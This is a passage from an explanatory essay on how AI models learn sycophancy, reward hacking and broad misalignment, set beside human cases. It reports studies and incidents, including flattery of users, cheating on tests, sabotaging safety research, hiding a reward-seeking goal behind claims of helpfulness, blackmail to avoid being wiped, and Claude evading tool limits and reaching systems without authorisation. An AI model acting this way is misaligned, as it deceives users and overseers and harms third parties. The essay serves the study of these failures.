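| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

These numbers are invented. The model learns to flatter once the weight passes one third, so raising it from 20% to 30% looks harmless, but a second such increase reverses what the model learns.

The ratings also record only what a user thinks at the time. Someone may like being advised to quit a job and regret following the advice a month later. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

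### Why testing did not stop the release

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the user trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and the new reward signal had trained the model to win that kind of approval, so a flattering model would probably do well.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of their pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

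By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff could see that the model was not behaving as they had intended. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The new prompt changed the model's situation, while the restoration replaced its weights with earlier ones. Nobody can return a person who has picked up a bad habit to an earlier state in this way. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over such problems, even when user trials look good.

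Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The model's flattery did violate the rule against sycophancy in OpenAI's Model Spec. But a model with a habit of giving agreeable answers would sound the same in conversation as one with a goal of pleasing people. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test whether the model also tried to please people in unfamiliar tasks, where the habit would not help.

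### Sycophancy since then

Withdrawing one update did not solve the wider problem of sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In one example from the study, described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been acceptable to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

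Sycophancy can also change how users behave towards others. In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

More recent models are still sycophantic. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one test, they asked the models who was at fault in 1,000 personal disputes, each told once from each side. They counted a model as sycophantic if it cleared the storyteller both times, because the two verdicts contradicted each other. DeepSeek did this in 43% of disputes on its consumer website and 82.3% through its API.

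The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic, though DeepSeek's result on that test was an exception. The largest gap had an odds ratio of 7.56, which would raise a 50% rate of sycophancy to 88%. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 studies had tested models mainly through the programmers' interface, so published figures may understate the sycophancy that ordinary users encounter.

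The most obvious kind of flattery has decreased. Klem and Peters also cite an earlier study by Kirgis and others, which rated open praise in long conversations on a scale up to 3. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 in ChatGPT, and its successor GPT-5 averaged 0.78. But a model that no longer praises users openly can still take their side in every quarrel.

Scores from different tests are hard to compare. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models abandon correct answers, and the least sycophantic on a test of personal advice. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which the question "are you sure?" alone made models change 46% of their answers. It also cites evidence that scores shift substantially when a user asks a question rather than making an assertion. Some of the changed answers may reflect uncertainty rather than sycophancy, since a person asked "are you sure?"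 may also take it as a hint that they are wrong.

### Whether feedback is to blame

Researchers have usually attributed sycophancy to preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The table averages their results across the models.

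| Type of sycophancy | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training made little difference on average. It raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increases came earlier, when the models learned from example answers. Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In all three models, the four datasets that activated it most strongly consisted of example answers.

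This does not rule out user feedback as a cause in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI was comparing its model with the previous version, and the new signal came from the thumbs-up button, whereas the smaller models learned from prepared datasets. The two stages also overlap, because developers often use existing models to write the example answers. If those models had already learned to flatter from human ratings, new models trained on their answers could learn it too. Models may therefore learn sycophancy from both imitation and approval, much as Twitter users seem to learn outrage.

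### A Claude model that learned to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied its wider effects in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). The insecure-code experiment had used examples that researchers chose because they were bad. Anthropic wanted to know whether something similar could happen under conditions close to its normal training.

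The researchers trained a pretrained Claude model on the kind of programming tasks that Anthropic uses for its products. On some of these tasks, the model could get full marks by cheating. It had already learned this, either from invented documents in its training data or from hints in its instructions. Yudelson and Ivanov note in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover the cheats without such help. The training was therefore realistic in most respects, but the researchers made cheating easier to find.

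As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* lists cooperation with hackers, framing colleagues and interfering with systems that monitor AI. When the researchers used the model as a programming assistant on a real safety research project, it tried to undermine work on preventing reward hacking. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Owain Evans says the exact rate matters little for safety, since a model that sabotaged research even 5% of the time would be unacceptable.

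When a user asked about its goals, the model sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, but that people would not like this. It then contradicted that reasoning by telling the user that its goal was to be helpful and harmless.

In another test, the model was handling customer service requests when it found a hidden message from hackers offering to free it from its restrictions in exchange for secret access to the system. It rightly refused, but in its reasoning it described refusal as a possible missed opportunity and said it was refusing because it might be caught. Anyone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour. However, written reasoning is not a complete record of what determines a model's actions, and Evans notes that it sometimes looks normal in models that misbehave.

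### When and how often it happens in other models

The timing is clearest in a smaller repetition of the experiment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with tests that an honest solution would fail. Wider misbehaviour increased just as the model began to cheat, and it did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

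In a version of the experiment that added documents about cheating, other misbehaviour stopped increasing once the model nearly always cheated. This form of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same problem, so when all of them cheat and score equally, the model has almost nothing left to learn. The model's character seems to change as it learns to cheat, whereas a person who cheats every day can keep changing as a result.

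Britain's AI Security Institute found a less consistent effect when it trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion weights (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Some learned about the cheats from hints in a prompt that also told them not to cheat, and others from documents. The table shows several of the runs with the most misbehaviour. The last column is from a test in which the model works for a trading firm that will give it a larger role if one more human manager breaks the rules, and the model can invent a violation.

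| Model and source of information about cheating | Misaligned, average of six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, hints | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, hints | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, hints | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

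Willingness to frame an innocent person in 65% of trials is serious, but that one test accounts for more than four-fifths of the 12.8% average. In these runs, the rate never exceeded 3.5% on the questions from the insecure-code experiment. The documents also made two of the four models more misaligned before they had learned to cheat, so cheating cannot have caused all the misalignment in the lower rows.

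Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning to cheat led to almost no other misbehaviour. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on many different programming tasks without telling them that cheating was possible. Both came to cheat often, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. They also cheated in new settings, including a game of chess. *Countdown-Code*, another study of open models, also found that learned cheating carried over to unfamiliar subjects. But Yudelson and Ivanov's models scored close to zero for misbehaviour on the six tests from Anthropic's study, except for one kind that Kimi had already shown before training.

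The same two models did become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about cheating may teach a model to treat cheating as a single trait of a certain kind of character, while a model that discovers many unrelated tricks may learn only those tricks. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak. These studies show that learning to cheat can lead to much worse behaviour in several models, but does not always do so.

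### What ordinary chat training repaired

Anthropic's researchers next tried to repair their model with standard safety training, which uses human preferences to reward good behaviour in conversations. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misbehaviour disappeared on tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, where the model uses software to carry out a task.

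A developer who judged this model by talking to it would have concluded that the repair had worked. The result resembles the local traits that John Doris describes in people. The model also lacks the third kind of robustness, because its good behaviour did not carry over to new situations.

The safety training consisted of conversations, which may be why problems remained in other kinds of work. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary of the study, more varied safety training did work, as did preventing the cheating. The original training therefore failed because it was too narrow, which developers can correct if they know where else to look for problems. An employer, by contrast, usually sees a new hire only in an interview and can't rehearse every task the job will involve.

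### Telling the model that cheating is acceptable

In one remedy, the researchers added an instruction during training saying that reward hacking was acceptable in these tasks, a form of the inoculation prompt already described. The model still learned to cheat, but Dubiński and colleagues report that its wider misbehaviour was 75–90% lower. The tests did not include the instruction, so the model was not simply following it. Anthropic has since begun using the technique to train Claude.

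Jose and Stastny confirmed the effect in Llama. Models that learned to cheat with the instruction present behaved about as well afterward as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, and some of their worst results came from models that had received such an instruction. But they trained only one model with each wording, and their models misbehaved so little overall that there was not much to prevent.

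Reframing can also hide a problem. Dubiński and colleagues applied it to the training examples drawn from Hitler's biography. Without reframing, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those examples. When training included an instruction about adopting an unexpected character, seven of ten models gave that name in at most 1% of answers. The rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers repeated the instruction in a later test. Some models took on the Hitler persona again even when the instruction was never to adopt unexpected characters.

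Those experiments fine-tuned the model on answers it had not written, whereas in Anthropic's study the model reasoned before answering and learned from its own answers. Both differences seem to help. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, the training instruction later made it give misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's version of the technique is therefore probably safer than the Hitler result suggests, though a hidden trigger could remain.

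Developers can also try to detect cheating and give it a low score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares this approach with reframing in a small model, using one set of tasks that rewards cheating at programming and another that partly rewards sycophancy towards medical patients. The best methods produced models that performed about as well as those trained where reward hacking was impossible. However, detection does nothing about cheating that developers fail to notice.

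### The comparison with self-perception

The effect of reframing resembles self-perception theory, an idea from social psychology. Around 1970, Daryl Bem argued that people partly learn what they are like by observing what they do, as an outsider would. A woman who notices that she keeps volunteering for the late shift may conclude that she is dedicated. If her manager had ordered her to stay, she would have less reason to think so.

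Bem used the theory to reinterpret an experiment that Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith published in 1959. Students spent an hour on very dull tasks, then received either $1 or $20 for telling the next participant that the tasks had been fun. When later asked for their real opinion, those paid $1 rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. On Bem's interpretation, $20 was enough to explain why they had said it, but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 concluded that they must have partly meant it. Festinger explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that Browning thinks changed some of the policemen's beliefs. Bem's explanation is easier to apply to a model because it does not require discomfort.

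In Anthropic's experiment, the instruction that cheating was acceptable played a similar role to the $20. Suppose an observer thinks an assistant has a 1% chance of being dishonest, and that a dishonest assistant would cheat on 90% of tasks and an honest one on 5%. After seeing it cheat once, the observer should raise that estimate to about 15%, and after seeing it cheat twice, to about 77%. But if the instructions allow cheating, an honest assistant might also cheat on 90% of tasks. Cheating would then not be evidence of dishonesty, and the estimate would stay at 1%.

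The persona account of emergent misalignment is similar. If an act has an innocent explanation, the characters who would do it need not be bad. But the student in Festinger's experiment drew a conclusion about himself, perhaps after thinking it over, whereas gradient descent changes a model's weights whether or not the model reasons about its character. The model presumably learned to link cheating with general wickedness from pretraining text about other people.

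A person who already believed something was allowed would have little reason to think worse of herself for doing it. Jose and Stastny tested whether the same holds for Llama by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. All four runs with the documents scored higher for misalignment than the five without, which would happen by chance only once in 126 times.

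The model's stated attitude had changed, but the association that made cheating lead to other misbehaviour apparently had not. Documents could create a new association, since a model trained on text describing reward hackers as judging acts by their consequences began to reason that way after it learned to cheat. Overriding an association from pretraining was harder. The documents contained about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with hundreds of billions or more in pretraining, so a larger set might have worked. They may also have backfired by making the link between cheating and misalignment more salient. The experiment used only one model, but its result does not fit a close comparison with human self-perception.

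Self-perception theory also implies that breaking an emphatic rule should do more damage than breaking a vague one. Yudelson and Ivanov told their models during training that reward hacking was terrible and evil. The models briefly cheated less, then returned to it, but showed almost no misbehaviour beyond that. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning and may have learned to ignore it.

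An excuse can help people keep a good opinion of themselves, but it can also make the bad act easier to repeat. The second effect appears in models too. In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to cheat soonest when its instructions encouraged cheating. Anthropic could accept more cheating because the tasks were only exercises. A government that told its policemen that killing was their duty could have kept them kind at home in the same way, but this would not have saved any of their victims.

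## Training models on reasons and good examples

Telling a model that cheating is allowed can limit what it learns from bad behaviour, but it doesn't teach the model to behave well. Developers have mostly tried to teach good behaviour with examples of an assistant giving good answers. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI tested what makes this training carry over to situations the training didn't include.

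### The test dilemmas and why Claude failed them

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional workplace dilemmas. In one, the model handles a company's email and learns that an executive is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. It could threaten to expose him unless he cancels the wipe. Two other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this behaviour in Claude.

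They considered three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or training for other skills might have had a bad side effect. They settled on the third, that the safety training had a gap. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations, so it gave Claude little guidance for tasks that involved using software tools. Claude then fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do.

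Several results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the persona account of emergent misalignment, since the good behaviour seems to have been tied partly to the Claude character. Models also misbehaved less after training on invented stories about well-behaved AI. Misconduct also fell while researchers repeated part of the reinforcement learning, which suggests that the rewards had not caused it. This last result is weaker than the others because they repeated only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so they could not have detected a side effect of training on programming, for example.

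### Correct refusals compared with explained ones

To reduce misconduct, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios, much like the tests, in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did nothing wrong and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Average misconduct on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant in the new examples still made the correct choice, but it was more likely to discuss its values and explain why the alternative was wrong. Training on these examples reduced misconduct to about 3%.

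Another dataset moved further from the tests. In these examples, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

| Added training data for Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases with correct choices | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like cases with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Test-like cases with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
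| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on about 28 times as much test-like data, but only because of how the researchers prepared the advice. Claude first drafted each answer while instructed to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. It then reread the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so moving the dilemma from the assistant to the user was not enough. The rewriting may have improved the recommendations as well as the reasons for them. The comparison between the two sets of test-like cases is better evidence that reasons matter, because both sets showed correct choices and the results were similar when the researchers made the datasets the same size.

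The researchers had turned off Claude's private reasoning, so the reasoning in these examples is the explanation a user would see. This leaves some doubt about what the model learned. Once a model has written that blackmail would betray basic ethics, it is unlikely to write a threat next. Training it to write such explanations could therefore improve its conduct without giving it a lasting concern for the victim.

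A separate automated audit covered many other kinds of misbehaviour, so it better showed how far the improvement extended. Training on the test-like cases did not reduce misconduct on the audit, even with the larger dataset. The model trained on advice did best. Anthropic saw a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on test-like dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Training on cases that resemble the test can therefore mislead a developer, because the score improves while most of the problem remains.

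### Documents and stories about good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching a model the constitution before teaching it to hold conversations. They trained a pretrained model on invented documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behaved well, then on a small set of ordinary chat examples. With a large, carefully prepared set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

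About 12,000 of the stories showed what the researchers called good "mental health". An AI character might set a boundary with a demanding user or accept criticism calmly, while the narrator described the character's thoughts. Adding these stories to the documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although none was specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AI would have worked.

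A model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Models that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often, which is some evidence against this. But some models had received more training documents, which could have improved all three results. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they believe, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. They may be able to describe Claude's values without fully sharing them, as a new employee can with a company's values.

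The researchers gave four versions of a smaller Claude model the same reinforcement learning, and the three that had already learned from the constitution documents kept their advantage throughout. However, this training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. It was more like a well-brought-up person joining a decent firm than a corrupt one. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

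Making the training exercises more varied also helped. Most of Anthropic's earlier safety exercises had been plain conversations containing a harmful request. The researchers added descriptions of software tools and more complicated background instructions to some of them. Models trained on the mixture improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

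### Identical examples, different values

Documents may work because examples alone are ambiguous. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, for example, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to value affordable things, but their only examples were conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. An assistant might have those preferences because it values affordability, favours American culture, or just likes the taste.

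The researchers trained two copies of a small pretrained model, one on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America. They then gave both models the same fine-tuning on cheese. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture.

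As with the insecure code, the examples fit both explanations equally well, so what the model learns from them depends on which explanation was more plausible beforehand. The documents changed which one was more plausible. Early schooling might prepare people for later influences in the same way. A recruit ordered to guard a village will interpret the order differently depending on what his teachers told him about the people who live there.

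Li and colleagues call the added stage "model spec midtraining" because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning and uses documents about a developer's specification for its model. They also tested it on dilemmas like Anthropic's, in which an AI handling a company's email learns that it may be replaced and could leak secrets or endanger an employee. In the specification for these tests, they explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

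| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The example conversations were short and involved no tools, so the good behaviour carried over to a different kind of task. But the documents dealt directly with self-preservation, which was also the subject of the tests. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about whether a model that has learned to accept replacement would also refuse to cheat a customer.

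The documents helped less as the researchers added more example conversations. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B showed almost no misconduct with or without the documents. The documents may therefore add little when a developer does extensive fine-tuning, though a harder test might still show a difference.

Li and colleagues also compared rules with reasons, using three specifications that contained the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another broke them into many narrower rules, and the third explained the values behind them at about the same length as the second. Both longer versions reduced misconduct, but the explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reasoning was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with the explanations.

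### Good behaviour that spreads

If training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, training on good behaviour in one field might make it better in others. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported this effect at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations about health, in which they rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. In one such conversation, a user cannot find a medical study that the assistant cited earlier and asks about it. A good answer withdraws the claim without inventing another source.

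The new model did better than one with the usual training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and 14 of the improvements were statistically significant. The largest improvements included less cheating at programming. On impossible programming tasks, where a model can succeed only by cheating, its honesty score rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1, but it still cheated often. On questions like those from the insecure-code experiment, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

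Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on conversations from 12 fields. It improved on 44 of 53 tests and became significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. The gains therefore came from what the scoring rewarded rather than from the subjects of the conversations.

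Part of the improvement came from the new model refusing more requests. On the alignment tests, it refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the model with the usual training. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals cannot explain all of the improvement, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered. On the 16 tests based on real use of OpenAI's products, the average improvement was 3.6 points. Improvement on these tests makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise tests, but its size suggests that the benefit to ordinary users may be smaller than the overall figure implies.

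These results bear on John Doris's view that people have local traits rather than general ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared many OpenAI models' scores on different alignment tests and found an average correlation of only about 0.11 between any two tests. How rarely a model flatters users is therefore a weak predictor of whether it cheats at programming. Yet a single factor accounted for 28% of the variation, more than the 15–21% expected by chance. Models, like people, seem to have some general tendency to behave well alongside many habits specific to particular situations.

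The researchers then tried to corrupt the models with a prompt to act as a bad medical adviser. Average scores on health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14 for the model with the usual training and from 0.46 to 0.34 for the model trained on good traits. Both models improved by about the same amount when a prompt asked for careful advice, so the model trained on good traits still responded to instructions in general.

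Fine-tuning on bad medical advice was a harder test. A model with the new training gave worse health answers afterwards, but its score on a broad test of misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without it. The smaller drop looks like protection against emergent misalignment, but some or all of that protection might have come from ordinary reinforcement learning, because the comparison model had not had any.

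In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiments with their own data and confirmed the results in one open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The effects were much weaker in the other models they tried. They suggest that their training data may not have been good enough to improve those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

### Pretraining text about AI

Science fiction and news reports describe many AI systems that deceive or attack people. If a model learns from such text how an AI is supposed to behave, it could come to act the same way. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained four 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training data consisted of invented documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

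The researchers then gave the models thousands of situations with two possible actions and counted how often each model chose the harmful one. The researchers had written documents to match some of these situations but not others.

| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choice, questions with matching documents | Harmful choice, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the internet | 45% | 40% |
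| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to questions without matching documents. The bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to those questions. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%, so even the worst model was closer to having no preference than to favouring harm.

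The difference shrank after fine-tuning and preference training but did not disappear. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary internet text. The model trained on documents about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one at this stage. Clear examples of bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to discourage in later training.

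Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and models this small cannot carry out long tasks. Tice and colleagues also found that the good documents did not protect a model from emergent misalignment, so a model can apparently start with better expectations of AI and still lose its good behaviour after narrow training on bad examples.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, tested the same documents on a more capable model, similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini. One version was trained on documents about good AI, one on documents about bad AI, and one on neither. All three were then trained on mathematics, programming and other reasoning. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the expected differences remained but were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on documents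 about AI mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the effect of documents lasts through reinforcement learning, but two differences between the experiments might explain it. OpenAI used stories about AI systems in general, while Anthropic's documents described the character and principles of the particular assistant it was training. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, while Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness. Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor example conversations alone worked nearly as well as both together. Documents may mainly affect what a model learns from later examples of good behaviour, in which case they would do little for a model that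 never receives any.

### Failures outside the tests

Most of these successes come from fictional dilemmas and small or older models. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has used their methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% for harmful behaviour on the dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues warn, however, that Anthropic's tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

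Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which also found that the most direct kind of training had narrow effects. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. As this ability grows, developers will find it harder to check whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that guide its actions.

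Claude's conduct on real websites gives some idea of what the tests miss. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of incident:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
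- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the harm minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious incidents that had come to light earlier. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. These cases are weaker evidence of bad values because Claude had reason to think that no real systems were affected, just as Milgram's results would be weaker evidence if his teachers had thought the shocks were fake.

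That excuse is less convincing for Claude Mythos 5, which Britain's AI Security Institute tested with internet access deliberately switched on. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The usual safeguards against hacking were off and the task called for hacking, so the 21% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as the four it had already identified, though most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to do such harm.

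Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the July and August incidents on weak security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness is close to what the blackmail tests measure. A model can therefore do well on fictional dilemmas about its own survival and still put a task ahead of other people when the conflict is less obvious.

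OpenAI had a similar experience with a model built to work on one problem for a long time. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, the model failed in ways that no pre-deployment test had caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and improve the model's training, and then restored limited access with closer monitoring.

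## What the cases share and where people and models differ

Six of the cases so far concern people and three concern AI models. Some percentages in the table are shares of people and others are shares of a single model's answers, so they are not directly comparable.

| Case | Source of pressure | What changed | Share affected | Reversibility | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram's laboratory | An experimenter's orders, for under an hour | Conduct | 43.6% over 21 versions | High once the experimenter left | Strong for conduct, indirect for values |
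| Reserve Police Battalion 101 | Comrades, orders and war, for 16 months | Conduct, and values in some men | 80–90% became killers | Killing ended with the assignment; values uncertain | Moderate: one unit, late testimony |
| Nazi schooling | Teachers and youth groups | Stated attitudes, probably values | About 10% committed antisemites, against 4% overall | Partly lasted over 50 years | Good for a generational effect, weaker for schools as the cause |
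| Delinquent friends and Twitter | Laughter, likes and shares | Mostly conduct | Outrage up 2–3% when approval doubled; no overall rate for teenagers | High: most young offenders cut back | Mixed |
| Unification Church | Workshops and compliments | Values, in those who stayed | 4% of guests after two years | High for people free to leave | Good count, no comparison group |
| Violent groups | Friends, relatives and isolation | Conduct, often beliefs too | Perhaps 1% of people with extreme ideas act on them | Poorly understood | Weak: few studies of people who drifted away |
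| Narrow training on bad examples | 6,000 pieces of insecure code | Conduct and stated attitudes on many subjects | 20% of answers to selected questions, 6% to a broader set | Mostly, though cues can revive it | Strong that it happens, varies by model |
| Flawed feedback | User ratings and tests that reward cheating | Conduct, and wider habits in some models | From almost none to 65%, depending on model and test | Complete with a saved copy, partial with chat training | Strong for cheating, mixed for its spread |
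| Reasons and good examples | Explained choices and invented documents | Conduct and stated attitudes, for the better | Misconduct down from 22% to 1–3% | Partly lasts through later training | Good on tests, weaker in real use |

If a fifth of the people in an office turn vicious, the others can refuse to work with them. But if a model gives vicious answers a fifth of the time, every copy of it does too, so there is no unaffected group to do the same.

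### Conditions that recur

Most of the cases involve approval. Friends laughed at boys' stories about theft, hosts complimented workshop guests, and ChatGPT users clicked the thumbs-up button on flattery. At Józefów, the fear of losing approval had a similar effect. The clearest exception is the insecure-code experiment, which shows that a model can be corrupted without approval, since the model only learned to reproduce examples and nobody scored its answers.

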